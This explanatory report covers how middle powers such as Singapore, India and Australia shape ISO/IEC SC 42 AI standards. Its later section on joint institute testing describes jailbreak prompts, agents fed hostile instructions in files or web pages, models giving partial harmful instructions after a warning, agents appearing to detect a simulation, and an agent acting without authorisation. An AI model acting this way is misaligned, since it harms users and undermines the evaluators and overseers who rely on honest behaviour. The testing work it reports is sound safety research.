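# How Singapore, India, Australia and other middle powers influence international AI standards

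## What are the international AI standards committee and the national AI institutes?

Singapore, India, Australia and other states try to shape how companies build and test artificial intelligence by taking part in international standardisation. Most of this work happens in SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the two largest international standards organisations. Many of these states have also founded AI institutes, government-backed bodies that test and study AI. SC 42 cannot force companies to follow its standards, and most AI institutes have no legal power over developers.

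### Standards and what "voluntary" means

A technical standard is a document that describes an agreed way of doing something. It may set the dimensions of a bank card, define a set of terms or list the steps an organisation takes to protect its data. Experts from companies, government agencies and universities write the text. ISO and IEC publish it once their member countries have reached consensus, which means that no important party still opposes it on a major point, though agreement need not be unanimous.

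These standards are voluntary. ISO and IEC have no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. A company may still have little choice but to follow a standard, because a legislature can write it into law and a large customer can require it in a contract.

ISO and IEC publish several types of document, and a document's type affects its authority. An International Standard needs the widest agreement. It can contain requirements, which an auditor can check, or only guidance. ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 standard on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society, contains only guidance.

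A Technical Specification needs less agreement than an International Standard and suits a field that is still developing. The *2026 Q1 Newsletter* (2026) of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the information technology committee of ISO and IEC, presents a new specification on the ecological design of digital services as ready for immediate use and as a foundation for a later International Standard, with early users' feedback guiding the changes. SC 42 has chosen Technical Specifications for its documents on unwanted bias in machine learning and on explaining what a model does.

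A Technical Report only provides information. For example, SC 42's report on the environmental effects of AI systems is an overview of topics such as workload, carbon impact and waste, and of ways to measure them. A country whose idea ends up in a Technical Report has reached readers around the world, but the report contains no requirements for auditors to check.

### SC 42

SC 42 is subcommittee 42 of JTC 1, the joint committee through which ISO and IEC write standards for information technology. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in JTC 1's work. A national body is the one organisation that represents a country in ISO or IEC.

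JTC 1 resolved to create the AI subcommittee at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and the boards that oversee technical work at ISO and IEC considered the proposal that November (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018, where its members voted to add societal concerns to the programme and to take over JTC 1's older work on big data. The two boards completed the ratification in May.

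SC 42 is the focus of JTC 1's work on AI, and it also gives guidance to other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields. It therefore writes mostly "horizontal" standards, which are general documents on vocabulary, data, risk or testing that the committees for medical devices, cars or banking can build on.

The United States has held the committee's two central posts from the start. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit that is the US national body, runs the secretariat. Wael William Diab is the chair, and his term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO. These posts bring knowledge and contacts but no extra vote, and ISO's rules require a chair to set national positions aside.

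National bodies join SC 42 as participating members, which have the right and duty to vote, or as observing members, which only follow the work. Both groups have grown, and the committee's output has grown faster. ISO's page for the committee listed six published standards in December 2020. *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (Diab, 2023) reported 20 by October 2023. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) gives the latest full count, with 40 published documents and 61 projects under way.

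| Date | Participating members | Observing members | Published | Under way | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 6 | 22 | ISO |
| October 2023 | 37 | 23 | 20 | 39 | Diab |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 40 | 61 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |

In the year before the last of these counts, SC 42 started 17 projects and published eight documents, so it took on work about twice as fast as it finished it. About a third of the member countries are developing nations. More than 800 experts contribute, and about 250 people attend a plenary meeting, half of them by video.

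Most of the drafting takes place in working groups, each under a convenor, the expert who chairs it. Five belong to SC 42 alone:

- WG 1, foundational standards, including terminology and management systems (convenor from Ireland)
- WG 2, data (United States)
- WG 3, trustworthiness, which takes in bias, robustness and explainability (Ireland)
- WG 4, use cases and applications (Japan)
- WG 5, computational approaches (China)

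SC 42 also shares six active groups with other committees, covering software testing, health informatics, functional safety, natural language processing, financial systems and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard). An Australian is one of the two convenors of the conformity assessment group. Neither Singapore nor India had a convenor on the September 2025 list. Ireland, with about five million people, had convenors for two of the five main groups, so a small country can lead a large share of the work.

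The newer projects include documents on reporting AI incidents, generative AI risks and testing AI systems. AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, are already in wide commercial use, but SC 42 had no separate project on them by the summer of 2026. It was instead adding agents to its existing standards, starting with the one on terminology, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an issue of USNC Current, the newsletter of the IEC's US member committee.

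### ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and AI Verify

Three documents or tools come up constantly in this field, and only one of them is the work of SC 42.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks, and how it reviews and corrects its procedures. SC 42 wrote it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and a company can have an outside auditor certify that it complies. The committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and published the standard in December 2023. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025), SC 42 aligned it with ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for information security, so a company that already follows the older standard will find the structure familiar. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives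 in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001, and stresses that the standard applies to the organisation's processes. It does not determine whether a particular AI system is too dangerous to release, which is left to the organisation, its contracts or the law.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) in January 2023 for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. Under its four headings, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, an organisation assigns responsibility, identifies its risks, measures them and acts on them. The framework is voluntary, and there is no certificate for it. In 2024 NIST added a companion on generative AI with twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions.

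AI Verify is Singapore's contribution. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched it in 2022 for companies that want to show customers and regulators how their AI behaves. It combines technical testing software with a checklist of questions about the organisation's processes. Companies receive a report but no certificate. SC 42's business plan lists a "crosswalk", a table that matches items in AI Verify with items in ISO/IEC 42001.

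### AI institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions that had one by October 2024: the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union. India and Australia followed later. Most of these bodies were originally called "AI safety institutes", although the British one is now the AI Security Institute.

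The British institute had about £100 million to spend until 2030, while the American one had roughly a dozen staff and $10 million for 2024 and 2025.

Testing is the main work of the British, American and Japanese institutes. Their staff run evaluations, which are sets of tasks that show how an AI model behaves and what it can do, for example whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. Araujo and colleagues group the institutes' activities around this core into research, standards and cooperation with other governments and with industry. They use "standards" broadly, to include an institute's own guidelines and test procedures. Such a procedure may later feed into an ISO/IEC document, but it does not have that document's status until the national bodies agree to it.

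These institutes have no legal power to make a developer hand over a model for testing, to delay a release or to impose a fine, so they depend on the developer's consent. The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of a binding law, is the exception among the seven. Critics quoted by Araujo and colleagues worry that close relations with companies could compromise the institutes' impartiality, and that the institutes might duplicate the work of existing standards bodies.

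The institutes have no seat in SC 42. Each country has one member there, its national body, such as Enterprise Singapore, the Bureau of Indian Standards or Standards Australia. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, tells anyone who wants to take part to contact the ISO member or IEC national committee in their own country. An institute's staff can therefore join the national group of experts that prepares their country's position, and the national body can nominate them to a working group, but only the national body votes. This is true even in the United States, where the AI institute is part of NIST and ANSI casts the vote.

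Organisations can also join SC 42 "in liaison", which lets them read documents and contribute to the work but not vote. ISO lists 29 such organisations, including the OECD, UNESCO, the World Trade Organization, the European Commission and Consumers International, but none is a national AI institute.

### Middle powers and their reasons for using standards

Here, a middle power is a state with real diplomatic and technical capacity that is neither the United States nor China. The usual examples are Singapore, India, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Most neither host the leading AI developers nor regulate them strictly.

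There is no agreed list of middle powers. India is the world's most populous country and has one of the largest economies, while Singapore is a city of about six million. South Korea has had a general AI law in force since January 2026. The United Kingdom has one of the strongest AI institutes and is home to much of Google DeepMind, so it fits the diplomatic half of the description better than the industrial half. Ireland has the influence in SC 42 that other small states would like, but it belongs to the European Union and applies the EU's binding AI law.

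Citizens and companies in these states use AI models that foreign firms build, mostly in the United States and China. A small market that imposes its own strict rules risks losing access to those models. Standards let these states influence the firms without compelling them.

Trade is one reason these standards matter. A firm in Singapore or Bangalore that sells AI software abroad would like foreign customers to accept the tests it has already done at home, and they are more likely to do so if both sides use the same standard. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must also base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a voluntary text from SC 42 can become the starting point for another country's law. These rules give some substance to ISO/IEC JTC 1's recruiting pitch that participants will help to "write the rules for global trade".

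Cost is a related reason. Dhiman argues that companies end up with duplicate controls and paperwork when they treat ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI law as separate tasks. Dhiman draws on documents and practitioners' accounts, and does not measure the savings from a common approach. The burden plausibly falls hardest on smaller exporters, which have fewer staff to share the work.

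Each participating member of SC 42 has one vote, whatever its size, so a middle power has a more equal say there than in most dealings with Washington or Beijing. But large powers are also active in writing the standards. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them general and 49 for particular sectors, according to the Chinese market regulator's figures in People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). That total extends well beyond SC 42, so it doesn't measure China's share of the committee's work, but it gives some idea of how much work a state with far larger resources can do.

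Taking part in the committee also builds a government's expertise. Its specialists see drafts long before publication and debate them with engineers from the companies whose systems they want to understand. For an institute that cannot demand information from developers, these discussions are a partial substitute, but only with companies that choose to send someone.

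## How does a country get its text into an international AI standard?

A country gets its text into an SC 42 document by proposing a project, writing the first draft and defending it through several rounds of comments and votes. The rules are in the 21st edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to ISO (2026), this edition came into force on 5 October 2026 and replaced a common text and three supplements with a single set of procedures for both organisations.

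### Preparing a position at home

Each national body runs a mirror committee, a group of experts that decides how the country votes and comments in the international committee. India's is LITD 30, run by the Bureau of Indian Standards. India is a participating member of SC 42, so LITD 30 has to answer every ballot. The agenda for its October 2024 meeting, the Bureau's *Thirty Eighth Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024), includes naming one or two experts for each SC 42 project and ranking the projects by priority. Those experts must attend all of their project's meetings.

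Mirror committees also take positions on other countries' proposals. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Outcome of 37th Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional committee LITD 30* (2024) records that, on 3 September, India's committee backed a Canadian plan to coordinate terminology but decided to oppose creating a new group for it. In October SC 42 gave the terminology material to an existing working group, much as India had wanted. The public record gives no reason for that choice, so it is hard to say whether India's view mattered. Members can also have little time to comment; after the September meeting, they had one day to send comments on a draft about unwanted bias.

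A participating member that fails to vote on a proposal or draft gets a reminder, and it becomes an observer if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks. Abstaining counts as taking part, and the Directives encourage a country to abstain when it lacks expertise or agreement at home. This makes abstention the natural choice for a small delegation with dozens of projects to follow.

### From proposal to publication

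ISO gives each stage of a project a two-digit code, and its catalogue adds two more digits for the step within that stage. A project at 40.00, for example, has just reached the enquiry stage.

| Code | Stage | Document | What it takes to move on | Normal time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | A proposal within 24 months | None |
| 10 | Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and five that name experts | 12 weeks |
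| 20 | Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group | None |
| 30 | Committee | Committee draft | Consensus, as the chair judges it | 8 weeks |
| 40 | Enquiry | Draft International Standard | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| 50 | Approval | Final draft | The same as at enquiry | 6 weeks |
| 60 | Publication | International Standard | None | None |
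| 90 | Review | Published standard | A decision to confirm, revise or withdraw it | Set by the committee |

A national body starts a project by submitting a new work item proposal, as can SC 42's secretariat, other committees and some liaison organisations. The proposer fills in a form, explains how the project fits the committee's business plan, nominates someone to lead it and supplies a first draft, or at least an outline. Overlap with existing work can draw objections at this stage. In resolutions from its April 2024 meeting in Seoul, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) expressed concern that a software committee's proposal on testing machine learning overlapped significantly with a document already in development.

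An accepted project goes to a working group. Members nominate its experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity, so an expert from India has no duty to defend an Indian position. Once the experts agree on a working draft, the secretariat sends it to all SC 42 members as a committee draft. This is the main opportunity for countries to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. A member that continues to object has a right to a hearing but no veto. If the experts already agree, the chair can skip the committee draft stage.

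At the enquiry stage, every national body in ISO and IEC can vote, including those outside SC 42. A country that votes no must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count. It cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes to the text. A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise it goes to a final six-week vote, when the technical content can no longer be changed. Comments sent at that stage are held for the next revision.

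The whole project has 36 months to reach the approval stage. ISO and IEC cancel it automatically if it misses that limit or has not reached the enquiry stage six months earlier. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Before October 2026, committees could choose among several timetables, and they sometimes chose one that was too short. *Opening Plenary Report, Versailles, October 2024* (Filip, 2024) lists a project on AI-enhanced nudging (the use of AI to steer people's choices) that needed to move from an 18-month to a 36-month track. The votes and comment periods in the table add up to only 38 weeks, so most of the time goes into drafting and working through comments.

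The first edition of a standard comes up for review within five years. The committee can then confirm it for up to 12 years at a time, revise it or withdraw it, so a country that lost an argument over the first edition can try again. SC 42 has already told its working group on foundational standards to start an internal review of ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard, 18 months before the formal review in 2027.

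Other document types have a shorter approval process. A Technical Specification skips the enquiry stage and needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority.

### A ballot in numbers

Suppose 16 participating members vote yes on a proposal, 6 vote no and 8 abstain. Abstentions do not count, so support is 16 out of 22, or 73%, which meets the two-thirds threshold. If the eight abstainers had voted no, support would have been 16 out of 30, or 53%, and the proposal would have failed.

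The proposer also needs people to do the work. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, such as SC 42, at least five of the 16 countries that voted yes must name experts. If only four do, the proposal fails, although the proposer can ask for another four-week ballot to find a fifth. Countries that voted no can still send experts later, but they do not count toward the five.

With the same numbers, a draft International Standard would fail at the enquiry stage, because no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative and six of 22 is 27%. The proposer could get the draft through by persuading one opponent to abstain, which would lower the negative share to 5 out of 21, or 24%. Two more yes votes from countries outside SC 42 would also be enough, because 6 out of 24 is exactly a quarter.

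A contested idea is easier to publish as a Technical Specification than as an International Standard, though it then carries less authority. An International Standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative. That rule does not apply to a Technical Specification, so a draft can pass without the bargaining an International Standard might need. If a draft International Standard fails at enquiry, the chair can recirculate it as a Technical Specification.

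If all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did, 13 of them could block an International Standard, but blocking a proposal or a Technical Specification would take 17.

### Where influence lies

The first draft matters because everyone else has to argue for changes to it. India's proposal on the quality of generative AI output, for example, came with the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Outline for Form 4*, which already defined "generative AI applications" and described the models behind them. Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25590* shows that the scope, the short statement of what a document covers, was also in place when the ballot opened in November 2024. The same wording appears in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 25590*, dated February 2026. Expanding the scope requires a two-thirds vote. The body of the text is much more open to change, since the project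 was still at the preparatory stage.

The project editor has more say than the formal rules suggest, because whoever turns conflicting comments into a new paragraph makes many small choices that nobody votes on. SC 42's 2024 records call the person in charge of a project the project editor. The 2026 Directives split the job between a project leader, who manages the work and normally leads the discussion, and an optional project editor, who maintains the text. Both must set aside national positions, and the editor follows the group's instructions.

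Convenors report their working group's recommendations to the plenary, the meeting of the full committee. David Filip of Ireland, who convenes the group on trustworthiness, opened the Versailles meeting in October 2024 with a list that included two new ballots, two longer timetables, a liaison with another committee and a change of editor. The plenary had approved all six by the end of the week. The group works by consensus, so a convenor cannot make up the recommendations alone, but much of SC 42's business is worked out before it reaches the plenary. Convenors serve terms of up to three years and can be reappointed without limit.

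Experts gain influence by staying for years, so a government that funds one for a single year will find it hard to compete with people who have taken part for six. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed nine people to 11 editors' posts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Five of the nine were still editors when the committee met in Versailles four years later, and two others were nominated there to edit new projects. Similarly, Japan's new convenor of the group on use cases had previously been the group's secretary.

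Countries also need to find allies early. The Directives forbid formal discussion of a document in official meetings while members are voting or commenting on it, so a proposer has to find its five supporters before the ballot opens. Even two participating members can make the committee discuss a committee draft at a meeting if they object to the secretariat's plan for moving it forward.

### Who held the posts at Versailles

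ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) is an unusually detailed public record of who edits AI standards. The committee reappointed editors to 27 posts, with two people holding two posts each. The table compares those posts with the reappointments of October 2020.

| Country | Editors' posts, October 2020 | Editors' posts, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2 | 4 |
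| United Kingdom | 4 | 4 |
| Japan | 1 | 4 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 |
| India | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 1 |
| Austria | 0 | 1 |
| Sweden | 0 | 1 |
| Singapore | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 27 |

Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Australia together held 12 of the 27 posts in 2024, compared with four for the United States and China. Middle powers therefore do a large share of the drafting, though most of that share belongs to Japan and South Korea. The count gives equal weight to a short Technical Report and a major standard, and it excludes the editors whom the committee nominated for new projects at the same meeting.

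At its Versailles plenary, SC 42 thanked 12 convenors, including those of temporary and advisory groups. Canada and Japan had two each, and China, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States had one each. The plenary also chose convenors for 2025 to 2027. Ireland took over the group on foundational standards from Canada and kept the one on trustworthiness, Japan kept the group on use cases, and the United Kingdom kept the group on software testing. An Australian became co-convenor of an advisory group on AI and sustainability.

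Versailles appears to be the most recent plenary whose full resolutions are public. The same countries still led the five main working groups in September 2025.

### What happened to India's three proposals

The plenary agreed to open ballots on six proposals, three of which had Indian editors. Members could object to opening a ballot or abstain, and the resolutions list the members that did either.

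| Proposal | Editor's country | Objected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification of data for machine learning | India | United States | Brazil |
| Reliability assessment of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |
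| Description of machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, South Korea, Luxembourg, Sweden |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | Australia, Brazil |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None | Brazil |

The resolutions do not give the objectors' reasons. A country may have objected because it disliked the topic, thought the draft was weak or saw an overlap with other work. The table shows that Australia objected to two of India's three proposals, so the middle powers did not act as a bloc, at least on this occasion.

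The most contested of the three proposals, on generative AI output, became a project. Its ballot opened on 11 November 2024. *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, a page from the German national body DIN, gives 17 February 2025 as the start of work on what is now ISO/IEC 25590. Germany had objected to the ballot, but a German mirror group is responsible for following the project, so Germany can still help improve the text. By February 2026 the project was a planned International Standard at stage 20.00. It is unclear from public records what happened to the other two proposals, on de-identification and reliability.

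India originally proposed that the committee write guidance for generative AI applications in general, but the version that went to a ballot covered only the quality of their output. The idea came up through the working group on use cases but went to the one on data, which has an American convenor. India got a project and kept the editor's post.

### Who sits in a national committee

Countries cast the votes in SC 42, but company employees do much of the work behind those votes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* has 43 entries for organisations and individuals, and a chair from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The entries include universities, government departments, Indian firms such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, and the Indian subsidiaries of ABB, Google, HP, Intel, Philips and Schneider Electric. Google,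 HP and Schneider attend as invitees. The Bureau's breakdown by category lists no consumer groups or regulators.

Companies were even more prominent in the delegation. India expected 14 people to take part in the Versailles meeting, in person or online. Eight of them worked for companies: four for Tata Consultancy Services, two for Infosys and one each for ABB India and Intel India. One worked for the Bureau itself. Shrikant Bhat, whom India nominated as editor of the generative AI project, works for ABB India, part of a Swiss-based group. A co-editor of another Indian project works for Intel India.

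The US mirror committee has a similar mix. In April 2024 INCITS, the American standards organisation that runs it, listed Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and IBM as participants, along with Futurewei (the US research arm of China's Huawei), Hitachi Vantara, Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, Nokia and Philips. It also listed NIST, several other government bodies and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list.

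Intel, HP and Philips appear on both the Indian and the American lists of committee members. A multinational can argue its case in several countries that each have a vote. Membership alone does not prove that these firms coordinate their positions or get their way, and an engineer at ABB India may well agree with colleagues at Infosys. A foreign subsidiary may also supply expertise that a country with few AI companies of its own would otherwise lack. But a "national position" is better understood as whatever the members of the mirror committee could agree on, which may have little to do with government policy.

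### How an AI institute can take part

An institute's staff can write comments in the mirror committee for the national body to submit. The national body can also nominate staff to a working group, where they can help draft the text and may become project leaders or convenors. In the working group, they speak for themselves, not for the institute. If the institute only wants to present its findings, a convenor can invite one of its specialists to up to two meetings as a guest.

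Becoming a liaison organisation is harder. At Versailles, SC 42 agreed to a Category A liaison with MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Category A organisations can propose projects and nominate experts, but their membership must be open to the whole world or a broad region, which excludes a national institute. An association of institutes might qualify if it became a legal entity.

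SC 42 also has a faster route for adopting a document that an outside organisation has already published. It can issue the document as a Publicly Available Specification, a type meant for urgent needs. The chair can open the ballot, voting takes eight weeks, and a simple majority is enough. An institute with a finished test procedure could in principle use this route if the text does not conflict with an International Standard. The specification lasts six years at most, unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

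### Four grades of evidence

Governments tend to describe any activity in SC 42 as leadership, so it helps to rank the evidence from weakest to strongest.

A country that hosts a committee meeting pays for the rooms and makes it easier for local experts to attend, but it gets no extra vote or special right over the text. India hosted the committee's 15th plenary in New Delhi in 2025, which drew more than 350 experts from 70 countries, according to Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership*. Singapore hosted the parent committee in May that year (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

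A country can influence a standard when its experts serve as editors or convenors, who shape the work from day to day. A country that fills these posts year after year clearly has people whom others trust. But this doesn't show that its own ideas reach the text, because officeholders must serve the international committee rather than their country, and a German editor may spend three years improving a Japanese idea.

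To start a project, a country must persuade at least two-thirds of the voting members that its topic deserves a document, and at least five members must commit people to work on it. India has done this with ISO/IEC 25590, and Singapore with ISO/IEC 42119-8, a project on testing. After that, the content can still change a great deal, and the project can still end without a published standard.

Showing that a country's text was adopted and is used elsewhere takes two checks. The first is to compare the country's original draft with the published document to see what survived. The second is to look for evidence of use abroad, such as a law that cites the document, a customer that demands it or a laboratory that runs its tests. Formal adoption by another national body is not enough evidence, because it may involve little scrutiny. For example, LITD 30's agenda for October 2024 set aside five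 minutes to consider seven SC 42 publications for adoption as Indian standards.

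## How did Singapore turn its own tests into an ISO/IEC project?

Singapore built its own tools for testing AI, used one in tests with other countries' AI institutes, and then asked SC 42 to write an international document on the same kind of testing. SC 42 approved the project, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, in 2025. It will be a Technical Specification on testing generative AI systems that take text and produce text. A working group was still drafting it in mid-2026.

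### Who does what in Singapore

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which launched AI Verify, regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries. Enterprise Singapore helps local companies grow and is the country's national body in ISO. According to AI Singapore's *AI Standards*, an AI Technical Committee formed in July 2019 represents Singapore as a participating member of SC 42. It therefore does the work of a mirror committee.

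IMDA also has a subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, which works with private companies on AI standards (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*).

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is closely tied to IMDA. Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes IMDA as the institute's overall government agency, responsible for baseline policy and for dealings with other institutes abroad. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the technical work, including the tests, in partnership with IMDA. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave the centre a $50 million grant, which began in October 2022.

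### The tools at home

| Tool | What it tests | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | How an AI system behaves, and the company's own processes | IMDA |
| Moonshot | A language model's answers to sets of prompts | AI Verify Foundation; the institute uses it for its tests |
| Starter Kit for applications built on language models | Complete products, such as a company's chatbot | IMDA |
| Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Generative AI applications in real use | IMDA, which ran an earlier pilot with the AI Verify Foundation |
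| Starter Kit for AI agents | What an agent does on the way to its result | IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation |

Moonshot is open source, so outsiders can rerun tests that the institute has published. It mainly tests models, while the first Starter Kit, released in January 2026, is for the applications that companies build around them. A bank's chatbot, for example, has its own instructions and filters and may have access to customer records, so it can leak information even if the underlying model did well in its tests. Singapore's institute has written about this distinction for other evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice, which is to build a realistic test environment and to measure how a system reached its result as well as the result itself.

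The Sandbox appears to have grown out of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought specialist testing firms together with companies already deploying generative AI. The government wanted the pilot to shape future standards and help create a market for outside testers, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

IMDA has also tried red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that specialises in such exercises, ran a challenge focused on Asia-Pacific languages and cultures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that the results gave Singapore material for new benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a defined scoring method. Red teamers can find a failure that nobody expected, and testers can then use a benchmark to check whether other models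 fail in the same way. ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 covers both methods.

The newest tool, the Starter Kit for agents, came out on 14 October 2026. It covers the tools an agent used, the information it accessed, the decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, introduced it after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation. In one, an agent booking a gym class removed another customer from the waiting list.

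Singapore was developing its domestic guidance and its international proposal at roughly the same time. Singapore says that the ISO/IEC project builds on AI Verify, the first Starter Kit and the Sandbox, but SC 42 members had finished voting on the project seven months before IMDA released the kit. IMDA may have had a draft of the kit by then, and the finished version can still influence the international text.

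### Testing with other countries' institutes

Singapore's institute gained much of its experience in joint tests with an international network of AI institutes. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

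In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. On one of them, which covered 14 languages, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

The second test, in February 2025, checked whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. The institutes translated 699 English prompts from three existing datasets into nine languages, though some translations were incomplete (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking", meaning attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore used Moonshot to run them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable,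 and staff from the institutes checked its judgements.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the five categories. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The model that acted as judge was also unreliable in some languages. It disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

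The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Singapore-led part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. Some tasks asked the agent directly to do something harmful. Others were innocent requests that involved a file or web page containing a hostile instruction. A third group had less obvious risks, such as a request to post a set of tweets, one of which included a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause harm outside the test.

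The larger of the two models passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%, both lower than the figures in the second exercise. These pass rates partly measure how capable the agents were, because an agent could fail by refusing an innocent request or using a tool incorrectly, as well as by doing something dangerous. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

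The most useful finding for anyone writing a testing standard is that the two automated judges often disagreed with the human reviewers. One disagreed in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, and in one case they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, so the institutes tested two major Indian languages without an Indian institute taking part.

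Both large exercises had other weaknesses. The main results came from a single run in each language, and translation errors may explain some of the differences. Seah and colleagues note that, with 156 tasks, a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. In a few cases the agents also appeared to detect that they were in a simulation. The institutes presented the exercises mainly as a way to improve their methods, which fits what the data can support.

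Singapore did more of this work than most members. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published reports to see which institutes led all or part of an exercise and which ran models themselves.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
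| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only Singapore and the United Kingdom led part of every exercise, though the reports may leave out some smaller contributions and the pilot report names only the three leaders. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own instruments. An institute that supplies the software and the scoring guide has a good deal of influence over what other members count as a safe answer.

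The network had published no fourth joint exercise by October 2026. Singapore has run smaller tests with individual partners, including one with South Korea on data leaks during routine agent tasks and one with Canada on the consistency of AI judges across languages.

The network published its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026 for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It refers them to IMDA's Starter Kit for advice on matching a test to a company's aims, and to Moonshot and the British institute's Inspect software for ready-made benchmarks. Singapore's material is therefore reaching evaluators abroad, although Singapore is a member of the network that published the guidance. The guidance excludes red teaming, so it can inform only part of ISO/IEC TS 42119-8. Network members plan to work on testing agents next.

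### The project's dates and status

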